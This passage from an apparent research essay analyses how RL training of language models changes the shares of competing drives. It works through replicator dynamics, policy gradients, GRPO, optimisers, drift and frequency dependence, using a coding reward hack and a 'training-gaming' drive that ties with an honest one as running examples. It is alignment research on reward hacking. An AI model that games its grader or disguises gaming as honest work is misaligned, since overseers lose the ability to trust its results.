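The formulas for two drives are exact, but researchers have also proved bounds that cover any number of options. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that with exact gradients and a step size of 2/5, the reward still missing after t updates is at most

1/(c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. They also proved that the missing reward cannot eventually fall faster than in proportion to 1/t. The upper bound is much too pessimistic for two drives. With p₀ at one in a million and s = 1, it guarantees a share of one half only after two trillion updates, whereas the exact solution needs roughly a million.

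With a third option, a bad initialisation can make the plain gradient slower than the two-drive formula suggests. Mei and colleagues simulated three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training was close to the best option after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best option started at 0.01, training first moved toward the option worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. If the best option started at 0.01 and competed only with the worst, the two-drive formula would give a time in the low hundreds of updates. The delays can be far longer in tasks with many successive decisions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the low probability of the best action, and describes a penalty that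 keeps probabilities away from zero.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, attribute the delay to the poor option, which lowers the average reward and so makes the common, middling option look better than average. Their method weights each term of the gradient by a function of the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. In the limiting version, below-average actions drop out of the update. Their method escaped the bad start much faster than the ordinary gradient did.

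For a rare best drive, their bound on the escape time grows at least as fast as 1/p₀. They describe this time as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, which doesn't mean that a rare drive spreads exponentially. The bound also has the combined starting share of all the less common options in its denominator, and the theorem applies only if the best option holds a sufficient fraction of that share. With two drives, there is no poor third option to remove, and the modified update is no faster than the plain gradient.

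An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its options open, has a similar limit. Mei and colleagues proved that it makes training converge exponentially, although to a mixture rather than to the best option alone. For two drives and a bonus of strength τ, the log-odds rise at the rate

p(1 − p) [s + τ ln((1 − p)/p)]

With an entropy bonus, the drive's growth rate is still multiplied by its share. At a share of one in a million, the negative logarithm of the share is only 13.8, so a bonus of strength 0.01 adds 0.14 to the drive's effective advantage. The bonus would add the same amount for an equally rare drive with no reward advantage.

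### How long must an advantage last?

A drive's advantage may not be constant. Developers may repair a faulty grader, or the rival may improve. Under the replicator equation and the plain gradient, s multiplies the whole growth rate, so a varying advantage changes only how fast the drive moves along its path. What counts is the running total of the advantage over time,

S(t) = ∫₀ᵗ s(u) du

The better drive reaches one half only if this total exceeds a threshold:

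- ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) under the replicator equation
- 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀), or about 1/p₀, under the plain gradient

The table used s = 1, so its replicator and plain-gradient columns also list these thresholds. A drive starting at one in 10,000 needs a total of 9.2 under the replicator rule and 10,017 under the plain-gradient rule.

Suppose the hack in the coding example starts with an advantage of 0.2, which then falls by a factor of e every 100 units of time. The advantage added up over time can never exceed 20. Under the replicator equation, that is enough for the hack to reach a share of one half if its starting share is above about two in a billion. Under the plain gradient, its starting share must be above about 6%. A hack that starts lower gains some share and then stalls as its advantage disappears.

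An advantage can therefore stay above zero forever without being persistent enough to give the drive a majority. If the advantage fades as 1/(1 + t), its total over time grows without limit, so the drive eventually passes 50% from any positive starting share. Starting from 1%, this takes 98 units of time under the replicator equation and about 10⁴⁷ under the plain gradient, which is longer than any training run will last. If the advantage fades as 1/(1 + t)², the total never exceeds 1, and even under the replicator equation a drive must start above 27% to gain a majority. A period of negative advantage subtracts from the total, so repairing a grader can undo earlier gains.

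Under GRPO, the total that matters is the total of s/σ. When the common drive succeeds at a steady rate a and groups are large, the total of s must reach roughly √(a(1 − a))/p₀. In the coding example this threshold is 0.4/p₀, which is less than half of what the plain gradient requires but still inversely proportional to the starting share p₀.

### When the samples contain no example

The equations describe an average over every episode the model might produce, but training uses only sampled episodes, called rollouts. If each update uses 2,048 rollouts, a drive with a share of one in a million controls an average of 0.002 rollouts per update, or about one every 488 updates. There is a 13% chance that it controls none during the first 1,000 updates, and until it controls one, its reward advantage cannot affect training.

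Suppose the 2,048 rollouts form 256 groups of eight, the rare drive always succeeds and its rival always fails. When the drive appears, its group pushes its log-odds up by √7/8, or 0.33. Averaging over all 256 groups reduces this push to 0.0013 at a learning rate of 1. The drive would therefore have to appear 774 times, over about 378,000 updates, for its odds to grow by a factor of e. The equation's smooth curve averages over long stretches without selection and the small jumps between them.

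If the rival drive can also succeed, some appearances of the rare drive have no effect. In the coding example, about 21% of the time, all seven faithful answers that accompany a hack also pass. Every answer in the group then earns the same reward, so the group produces no update.

A single success is also weak evidence about why the answer succeeded. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a group contains only one successful answer, the part of the GRPO update that comes from successes has no averaging to reduce its noise. Because every part of the answer gets the same credit, a lucky appearance of the drive in a network might strengthen some incidental feature instead of the drive.

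### Adam

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. In an idealised case where the log-odds are a separate parameter and the gradient has no sampling noise, these two quantities are almost equal, whatever the share or the reward advantage. Their ratio is about 1, so the log-odds rise at a roughly constant rate and the share grows exponentially. Even with an advantage of 0.001, a drive would grow from one in a million to one half in about 13.8 units of time, far faster than under the replicator equation.

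Sampling noise removes much of this effect. Suppose Adam averages over many updates of B rollouts each, and only the rare drive, with share p, succeeds. If Bp is well below 1, the average gradient is proportional to p, but its typical size is close to √(p/B) because rare, large gradients dominate it. Adam's step scales with the ratio of the two, √(Bp), so the drive's share again grows at a rate proportional to p^1.5. With 2,048 rollouts per update and a share of one in a million, growth starts at about 4.5% of Adam's noise-free speed.

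Real networks depart further from the ideal case because no single parameter holds the log-odds. Each weight's gradient combines contributions from every task and drive that uses it. If the rare drive contributes only a small part of that gradient, Adam rescales by the size of the whole and does not amplify the drive's part relative to the rest.

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. With the larger Qwen model and the longer response limit, SGD averaged 70.0 on mathematics and science benchmarks against AdamW's 69.5. In one coding comparison, SGD led by 8.7 percentage points. AdamW divides each parameter's update by that parameter's typical gradient size. They found that the standard deviation of these sizes across parameters was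 about 22 times as large in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning.

This suggests that Adam's rescaling may often act more like a single overall step size than the idealised boost for rare drives. The comparison isn't decisive, because the gradients were also smaller in reinforcement learning, and relative step sizes depend on the spread compared with the average. The benchmarks also measured overall performance, not the growth of any rare behaviour. SGD needed a much larger learning rate, so the results don't show that one can swap the optimisers without changing other settings. In supervised language modelling, *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD falls behind mainly with large batches.

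### Clipping

GRPO usually includes a clipping rule from an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. The rule compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. With the common limit of 0.2, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a token in a successful answer once that probability has risen by 20%. Clipping changes nothing if the two policies are the same, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out. It can have an effect when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, or when the software that generates answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them.

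A limit on the ratio is much tighter for rare tokens. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* reports that the tokens affected by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, and it raises that limit to give uncommon tokens more room. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that raising a token from 0.0001 to 0.01 triggers clipping because its probability grows by a factor of 100, even though less than one percentage point of probability moves, while lowering another token from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 points and may not trigger it. The paper proposes limiting the amount of probability that moves instead.

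Clipping probably doesn't hold back a very rare drive, however. A rise of 20% per batch would take a drive from one in a million to one half in about 72 batches, but under the plain gradient or GRPO with ordinary group sizes, a rare drive grows by far less than 20% per update on average. The limit matters more for sudden jumps, such as when several updates reuse a batch that contains one unusual success. Even then, it applies to tokens rather than drives, so if the choice of drive depends on ten successive tokens and each token's probability rises by 20%, the probability of the whole sequence rises by a factor of 6.2.

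## What happens to drives that earn the same reward?

An honest drive and a training-gaming drive may earn the same reward, because both can lead the model to give the answers the grader rewards. The replicator equation keeps the ratio of their shares fixed. Under the plain gradient, the more common of the two grows relative to the other for as long as some worse drive remains, and its share approaches 100% in the limit. Real training also uses a finite number of sampled episodes, so chance can help determine which drive prevails.

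### Why the more common drive pulls ahead

Suppose drives 1 and 2 both earn r on average, and drive 1 has the larger share. Under the natural gradient, both logits rise at the rate r, so the log-odds between them stay put. Under the plain gradient, each logit's speed includes the drive's own share, and the log-odds of drive 1 over drive 2 change at the rate

(w₁ − w₂)(r − R)

where R is the average reward of the whole mixture. If a worse drive remains, R is below r, and the lead grows. If every drive earns r, then R = r and nothing moves. The amplification is therefore a by-product of learning. It happens only while training is removing something worse.

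Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive the same effect in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* for GRPO with several correct answers to one prompt. In their formula, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, multiplied by the advantage that all correct answers share. They conclude that the drift strengthens as the gap widens, but this holds only if the shared advantage stays constant. With large groups, that advantage equals √((1 − R)/R), where R is the fraction of answers that are correct. It falls from 0.5 when 80% of answers are correct to 0.1 when 99% are, so the feedback weakens as the model makes fewer mistakes.

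Barzdukas and colleagues prove the amplification for any number of drives with the same reciprocal coordinates, vᵢ = exp(−zᵢ), that they use to show that worse drives die out. Since the gap c = v₂ − v₁ between tied drives stays fixed, the ratio of the shares is

w₁/w₂ = v₂/v₁ = 1 + c/v₁

While a worse drive remains, drive 1 earns more than the average, so v₁ falls and the ratio rises.

### The final split

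The proof leaves open how the tied drives divide the model in the end. If v₁ levelled off above zero, the runner-up would keep a lasting share. If v₁ fell to zero, the leader would take everything. A short further argument settles the question. Adding up the plain gradient's speeds for all the logits gives

Σᵢ dzᵢ/dt = Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − R) = R − R = 0

The sum of the logits is therefore constant, and so is the product of all the vᵢ, which equals e raised to minus that sum. Barzdukas and colleagues had already shown that v grows without limit for every worse drive, so the product of the tied drives' coordinates must shrink to zero to keep the whole product constant. The leader has the smallest coordinate among them, so if v₁ stayed above some positive number, the others would too, and their product could not go to zero. So v₁ goes to zero, and the ratio w₁/w₂ grows without limit. However small the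 leader's initial margin, the weight of every drive that started behind it goes to zero. Drives that share the lead exactly stay equal and split the model evenly.

Suppose an honest drive starts with a share of 0.5, a training-gaming drive with 0.3 and a careless drive with 0.2. The first two always earn a reward of 1 and the careless drive always earns 0. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of the honest share to the training-gaming share stays at 5 to 3, so they end at 0.625 and 0.375. Under the plain gradient, the shares move as follows.

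| Time | Honest | Training-gaming | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| 330 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.0006 |
| 17,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

These numbers are also consistent with the argument. If each v starts at one divided by the drive's share, the three coordinates are 2, 3.33 and 5. Their product is 33.3, and the coordinates of the tied drives differ by 1.33. At time 330 the coordinates are about 0.21, 1.54 and 103, with the same product and the same difference.

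The takeover is slow because the gradient shrinks as the careless drive disappears. Once that drive is nearly gone, the average reward is nearly 1, and the runner-up's share falls only as 1/√t. A real run would probably stop with both tied drives still present. Reversing the starting shares of the honest and training-gaming drives would reverse the outcome.

The leader gains more over the other tied drive when the model fails more often at the start. Suppose the tied drives start at the same ratio of 5 to 3, but the careless drive has a share of 0.9. When the careless drive's share has fallen to 0.01, the honest drive has 0.93 and the training-gaming drive has 0.06. From the starting point in the table, they would have 0.78 and 0.21 when the careless drive reaches the same share. We should therefore expect the leader's advantage to grow more on hard tasks, where the model fails most of the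 time at first.

Exact ties are unlikely, but the same mechanism affects near-ties. If the training-gaming drive earns 0.01 more than the honest drive, it eventually wins under either rule. Under the replicator equation, it catches up with the honest drive after 51 units of time. Under the plain gradient, it first falls further behind and catches up only after about 400.

### Winner-take-all under GRPO

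GRPO's division by the spread of rewards changes every logit's speed by the same factor. With large groups, it alters how fast the shares move but not the path they follow. Rad and colleagues found the same winner-take-all result for GRPO, independently and by a different route. They track each correct type's share of the correct answers, written yⱼ, and show that a type grows when

yⱼ > Σₖ yₖ²

In the example, the tied drives start with 0.625 and 0.375 of the correct answers, and the threshold is 0.53, so the first grows and the second shrinks. With three correct types starting at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.345, so the middle type grows a little until the threshold rises past its share. The order of the types never changes, so the one that starts largest always wins. An exact tie in shares is an unstable equilibrium, since any small disturbance grows.

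Tied types of wrong answer, by contrast, become more equal. This happens because the gap between the reciprocal coordinates of two equally bad drives stays constant while both coordinates grow without limit, so their ratio approaches one.

Rad and colleagues also calculate how fast the losing correct types disappear. With a perfect grader and one type of wrong answer, they fall as 1/t. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the spread of rewards levels off and the formula gives 1/√t. This is the same rate as in the three-drive example, which involves no division by the spread.

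### Neutral drift

So far the shares have followed averages. Population geneticists describe chance with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each new generation consists of N random draws from the previous one. A type with frequency p has an expected frequency of p in the next generation, with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies this model to language models trained on text from earlier models. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)ᴹ, so rare words disappear first even though nothing selects against them. A word with a frequency of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100 words.

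*Structural Drift* explains that random sampling eventually either eliminates a type or leaves it as the only one. An eliminated type cannot return, so every type's final frequency is zero or one, and its expected final frequency equals its probability of ending at one. Sampling does not change the expected frequency, so a type that starts at frequency p has probability p of becoming the only one left.

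Biologists call this outcome fixation. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a formula for its probability that includes selection. If a type has a constant advantage s per generation and starts at frequency p, the probability is

u(p) = (1 − exp(−2Nsp)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

Kimura's own version for diploid organisms has 4Ns in place of 2Ns, because each individual carries two copies of a gene. The form for single copies appears in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations*, a paper on evolutionary genetics. For a drive that starts at 1%, the fixation probability is

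- 0.01 if the drive is neutral
- 0.18 if 2Ns = 20
- 0.86 if 2Ns = 200

A rare drive with a real advantage can therefore still lose by chance, and a slightly worse drive can win. For example, a drive that starts at a share of one half with 2Ns = −2 takes over with probability 0.27. When the absolute value of 2Ns is well below 1, selection has little effect on which drive wins, so the drives are effectively tied.

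To apply the formula to training, one needs a learning rule whose noise has the Wright–Fisher form. Cross's rule does, because it applies each sampled change directly to the shares. If each update averages over B episodes, the learning rate is α and the mean squared reward is q, the variance of a tied drive's share after one update is

α² q p(1 − p) / B

This matches a population of size N = B/(α²q), and the quantity 2Ns in Kimura's formula becomes 2Bs/(αq), where s is now the reward advantage. With B = 2,048 episodes per update, a learning rate of α = 0.1 and two drives that each succeed about 80% of the time, so that q is 0.8, an advantage of 0.0004 is enough to make 2Ns about 20, and an advantage of 0.004 makes it about 200.

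Neutral drift is also slow with these settings. Over 1,000 updates, a tied drive with half of the episodes would typically gain or lose about three percentage points. At the same learning rate, 1,000 updates are 100 units of time, over which the honest drive in the table rose from 0.50 to 0.81 under the plain gradient. Smaller batches or larger steps would make drift faster, but chance alone would probably settle few ties in a run of ordinary length.

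### How the gradient changes the noise

The amount of drift depends on the update rule, just as the speed of selection does. With two tied drives, a sampled plain-gradient update moves the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p when the first drive is in control and −p when the second is. Those two values have a variance of p(1 − p). Turning a small change in log-odds into a change in share multiplies it by p(1 − p), which multiplies the variance by the square of that factor. The variance of the share is therefore proportional to

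[p(1 − p)]³

A natural gradient divides the log-odds step by p(1 − p), which cancels the softmax factor and leaves a variance proportional to p(1 − p), as in the Wright–Fisher model.

When a tied drive has a 1% share, its typical random movement under the plain gradient is about a hundredth of that under the natural gradient. A rare drive is therefore unlikely to recover by chance, but also slow to disappear that way. Kimura's formula does not apply here, because the noise shrinks so quickly near the edges that a share can approach zero without reaching it.

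Rad and colleagues compare finite sampling in GRPO to genetic drift and add noise with a variance of p(1 − p) directly to the shares. That variance suits Cross's rule, but GRPO's samples change the logits, so the variance should be proportional to the cube of p(1 − p). Their equation therefore probably overstates the drift of rare drives. GRPO groups in which every answer earns the same reward add no noise. If the only drives left are tied and always succeed, both selection and drift stop.

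Noise matters more when training amplifies it. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, so that they could observe every probability exactly. Even when all the outputs started equally likely, the policy collapsed onto one of them under GRPO, and which one was arbitrary. By chance, one output was sampled more often and gained a small lead, which the plain gradient then amplified.

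They describe the collapse as irreversible once an output's probability falls well below one over the number of samples, but the equations only make recovery unlikely in a run of realistic length. The output will still turn up occasionally in a long enough run, though each appearance adds very little to its probability.

### Premature commitment

The replicator equation preserves ties and lets rare drives with an advantage spread quickly, but sampling can undo both properties. An exact natural gradient uses each drive's average reward, while an episode gives only the reward of the drive in control. The standard correction divides that reward by the drive's share, adds the result to its logit and leaves the other logits alone. This is right on average, but single updates can be very large. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 earned by a drive with a share of 0.01 raises its logit by 100.

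Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the plain gradient avoids the problem because it also multiplies by the share, which cancels the division. They tested a version of neural replicator dynamics, the method that skips the softmax in the policy gradient, with an adjustable limit on how much the division could inflate an update. In a simple game of catching falling balls, learning was clearly less reliable with the full division than with the strongest limit. In a pole-balancing task, the limit made little difference, and the method did substantially worse than the plain gradient at every setting.

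In theory, sampling can do worse than add variance. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a sampled natural gradient can settle permanently on any option, including the worst, with positive probability. The proof assumes a single best option and fixed, positive, noise-free rewards. Because every reward is positive, sampling an option always makes it more likely, so the policy may keep sampling the same option until it almost never tries another.

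Suppose that in the coding example faithful work always earns 0.8 and the hack always earns 1, with equal starting shares, a step size of 1 and one episode per update. If the faithful drive controls the first episode, its share rises from 0.50 to 0.83. A second faithful episode raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.97. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives a 36% chance that the faithful drive controls every episode and the hack never appears. The hack has only a 41% chance of controlling every episode, despite its higher reward, whereas under the exact natural gradient it would always win.

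The difference comes from how fast an update rule commits to an option when it samples nothing else, which Mei and colleagues call the committal rate. Under the natural gradient, the probability of trying another option shrinks exponentially during an unbroken run of one option, so there is a positive probability that the run lasts forever. Under the plain gradient, the probability shrinks only as 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity over an endless run, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. Mei and colleagues proved that the sampled plain gradient converges in probability to the best option.

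They also proved a trade-off for methods that commit to the best option and to some worse option at equal rates. If sampling the best option never hurts such a method's progress, the method cannot both be certain of finding the best option and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. Outside information can remove this conflict. For instance, subtracting a baseline between the best and second-best rewards makes every inferior option less likely when the policy samples it, though in practice nobody knows in advance where to put such a baseline.

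The theorem does not cover exact ties, but the same calculation does. If two drives both earn 1 and start with equal shares, each has a 41% chance of controlling every episode from the first onward. Under the exact replicator equation, their shares would stay equal forever. Larger batches and smaller steps make this early lock-in much less likely, and subtracting the drives' common reward would prevent it entirely in this example.

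Mei and colleagues suggest running several copies of a fast method and keeping the one with the highest reward. The probability of failure then falls exponentially with the number of copies. This works when the wrong option earns less, but it doesn't protect against a training-gaming drive that ties with an honest one, because the copies would earn the same reward whichever drive they ended up with.

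### Ties in language models

Tasks with several correct solutions provide a partial test, since each correct solution earns the same reward. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such tasks, including graph colouring, algebra and Python programming. Each task's grader checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

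Reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced this probability in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of task and three training methods. In the most extreme case, the number of held-out Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22, out of 128.

This fits the plain gradient and GRPO better than the replicator equation, which predicts no systematic change among tied solutions. It is weaker evidence about why diversity fell, because parameters that many solutions share could also favour some of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to the same feedback between sampling and reinforcement. To interrupt it, they store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all the stored examples equally, which raised both accuracy and diversity. The method requires a grader that can tell the solutions apart,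 so it would not preserve an honest drive whose answers are identical to those of a training-gaming one.

If rewards are random and independent of the answer, every drive earns the same on average and the expected plain gradient is zero. Yet according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

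One proposed explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule breaks the tie. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the argument that clipping limits rare tokens more tightly and so may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. If so, clipping would favour common drives even when all the remaining drives earn the same reward, which the plain gradient does not do. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that the researchers who proposed this explanation also saw occasional strong runs without clipping. Neutral drift could produce such runs if it strengthened a useful habit by chance.

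Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, or suspect that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The training prompts also matter. When trained with random rewards on general chat prompts instead of mathematics, the Qwen model improved little on the same benchmark and got worse on another.

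## What would let two drives coexist stably?

If reward alone changes the drives' shares, two drives coexist stably only when each earns more reward than the other while it is rare. A fixed difference in reward rules this out, because the same drive is ahead whether it is rare or common. Stable coexistence therefore requires frequency dependence, in which a drive's reward changes with how common it is. So far, the evidence for frequency dependence in language models concerns answers rather than drives, and the best-studied case works against coexistence.

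### Why constant rewards rule it out

Let p be the share of the second drive and s its reward advantage. The share changes at the rate p(1 − p)s under the replicator equation and [p(1 − p)]²s under the plain gradient. If s is constant and not zero, both rates are zero only at p = 0 and p = 1, so no mix of the two drives is an equilibrium. If s is zero, every mix is an equilibrium, but only a neutral one, because the shares don't return to their earlier values after a disturbance.

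GRPO's subtraction of the group average doesn't help two drives coexist stably. As a drive becomes more common, the average moves closer to its reward, but GRPO subtracts the same average from both drives' rewards, so the gap between them stays the same. Dividing by the spread of the rewards changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

### An advantage that falls as the drive spreads

If a drive's advantage depends on its share p, we can write it as s(p). A mix of the two drives stays constant where s(p) = 0. It is stable if s is falling at that point, because a drive slightly above that share is then at a disadvantage and shrinks back. If s is continuous, positive when the drive is rare and negative when it is common, at least one stable mix must exist. For the drives to coexist, a falling advantage must reach zero while both are present. With s(p) = 0.2 − 0.1p, the advantage shrinks as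 the drive spreads but stays positive, so the drive still takes over.

The standard example in biology is the hawk–dove game, which Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund cover in their 1998 textbook *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*. Two animals contest a resource worth G. Two doves share it, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each gets (G − C)/2 on average, where C is the cost of losing a fight. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk's advantage over a dove is

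s(p) = (G − Cp)/2

Hawks do well among doves and badly among other hawks. If C is larger than G, the population settles at a hawk share of G/C.

A small change gives the coding example the same structure. Suppose the grader catches hacks more often as they become more common, so that a hack earns 1 − 0.5p on average, while faithful work still earns 0.8. The hack's advantage is then

s(p) = 0.2 − 0.5p

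which is the hawk's advantage when G = 0.4 and C = 1. It reaches zero at a share of 0.4. Near this mix, a small deviation shrinks at the following rates:

- 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 under the replicator equation
- (0.4 × 0.6)² × 0.5 = 0.029 under the plain gradient, with the log-odds as the one adjustable number

The deviation therefore falls by a factor of e in about 8 units of time under the replicator equation and 35 under the plain gradient. Under GRPO with large groups the rate is 0.072, because both drives succeed 80% of the time at this mix, which makes the standard deviation of rewards 0.4.

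A drive that has become very rare recovers much more slowly under the plain gradient than under the replicator equation. If the hack's share drops to one in a million, recovering to 10% takes about 60 units of time under the replicator equation and about five million under the plain gradient. The stable mix is the same under both rules, but a plain-gradient run that moves far from it may never return in practice.

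Under frequency dependence, training also no longer guarantees that the average reward will rise. A policy gradient normally doesn't account for how a shift in the shares will change later rewards. In the coding example, the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.82 as the hack spreads to 20% of episodes, then falls back to 0.80 as the hack reaches 40%. In the hawk–dove game with the same advantage, the average payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.12 as hawks spread from almost none to 40%.

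### Where training could produce this

Some common additions to the reward favour whatever is rare. If we treat each drive as a single answer, an entropy bonus of strength τ adds τ ln((1 − p)/p) to the advantage of a drive with share p, which is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above. If the difference in reward between two drives is constant, they settle where the log-odds of the better-rewarded drive equal that difference divided by τ. In the coding example, the hack would settle at 88% of episodes with τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.01, faithful work would make up only about two episodes in a billion, so a mix can be stable without mattering in practice. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also creates a stable mix, but the shares depend on where training began.

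Graders that adapt to a common trick could also let two drives coexist stably. Rad and colleagues note that a grader's error rates may drift as the model and the grader change together. In their model, the direction of training depends on Youden's index, the probability that the grader accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Right and wrong answers could coexist if the index were positive when wrong answers are common and negative when they are rare. The adaptive grader in the coding example meets this condition, since its index is 0.5p − 0.2.

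Whether the hack survives an adaptive grader depends on whether the grader's detection rate can fall again after it rises. Suppose the rate moves toward 0.5p, where p is the hack's share, closing a tenth of the remaining gap per unit of time. Under the replicator equation, the hack's share then oscillates around 0.4 with a period of about 64 units, and the oscillations die out. But if developers add a check whenever they see the hack and never remove one, the detection rate only rises. Once it passes 0.2, the hack does worse than faithful work at every share and disappears. This outcome may be more realistic, because permanent fixes are common in software.

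Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, seems able to create frequency dependence if the copies change as the model learns. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner faces a fixed environment only while the other agents are not learning. In a related reward that *Elo-Evolve* (2026) describes for language models, a judge compares the model's answer with an opponent's answer to the same prompt, and the model earns 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. If the opponent is a frozen model, each drive's average reward is constant, so the reward creates no frequency dependence.

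Even if the opponent is a copy of the current model, this kind of reward cannot hold two drives together. Suppose the second drive beats the first with probability a, and each drive wins half of its contests against itself. The rewards are

r₂ = p/2 + (1 − p)a

r₁ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)/2

and their difference is a − 1/2, whatever the shares. The drive that wins more often takes over. With three drives that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, the shares can circle endlessly around an even split, but they don't settle there. A stable pair needs a contest in which both sides can lose. In a bargaining task, for example, a stubborn drive might do well against a flexible one but fail to reach any deal with itself, which is the hawk–dove game again.

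### When training rewards whatever is common

Majority voting works against coexistence because it favours whatever the model already prefers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on problems that have no answer key. It samples several answers to each problem, and the answers that match the most common one earn the reward. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong an opposing force must be to stop one answer from taking over.

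Their simplest case uses an agreement reward, which is the probability that another sample gives the same answer. Answer i, with probability pᵢ, therefore earns pᵢ, and the average reward is S = Σⱼ pⱼ². They add a smoothing term of strength c to the training loss, which pulls the policy toward equal probabilities for all n answers. Under the natural gradient, the probabilities obey

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

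Under the plain gradient, the same right-hand side gives the logit's rate of change, dzᵢ/dt. Hwang and Hwang proved that the two versions have the same rest points and that a rest point is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other.

To find the rest points, suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the leader's speed to zero and cancelling a common factor gives

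c = n M(1 − M)/(n − 1)

The leader's probability grows while the right-hand side is greater than c and shrinks while it is smaller. The right-hand side equals 1/n when all answers are equally likely, rises to n/(4(n − 1)) when the leader has half the probability, and then falls toward zero. These two values, which are 0.1 and 0.278 for ten answers, separate three regimes of c.

- Below 0.1, almost every starting point leads to collapse onto one answer.
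- Above 0.278, every starting point leads to equal probabilities.
- Between 0.1 and 0.278, both outcomes are stable and the starting point decides between them.

The table gives the leader's fate for ten answers when the other nine start equal.

| Smoothing strength c | Leader grows if it starts above | Leader's final probability if it grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
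| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | it never grows | – |

"Collapse" here means that one answer dominates. The smoothing term keeps the others present, so even a collapsed policy is technically a stable mix. Preventing collapse early takes less smoothing than undoing it later. If the answers start almost equal, a smoothing strength just above 0.1 is enough to prevent collapse, but once the leader has half of the probability, only a strength above 0.278 will reduce its share.

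With only two answers, both boundaries equal 0.5, so the middle regime disappears. One answer then always leads, and the starting point determines which.

The smoothing also can't correct the model when its most probable answer is wrong. Hwang and Hwang proved that any exploration term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. Below the lower boundary, the answer that starts with the highest probability almost always wins, whether or not it is correct.

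### The selection–mutation equation

Biologists add mutation to the replicator equation by letting individuals change spontaneously from one type to another. *Statistics of the number of equilibria in random social dilemma evolutionary games* (2021) describes the general form, in which a table lists the probability of each change. The ordinary replicator equation is the special case in which individuals never change type. Under the natural gradient, Hwang and Hwang's smoothing term is a uniform mutation rate. They identify the whole equation as the selection–mutation equation that Hofbauer published in 1985, applied to a coordination game, where players earn a reward for making the same choice.

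According to *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space*, mutation moves the stable mix in the hawk–dove game only slightly but can change the number of possible outcomes in a coordination game. In the coding example with the adaptive grader, uniform mutation of strength 0.01 would raise the hack's stable share from 0.40 to about 0.41. Mutation can also preserve a drive that selection would otherwise eliminate. If the hack's advantage were a constant 0.2, mutation of the same strength would keep faithful work at about 2.4% of episodes.

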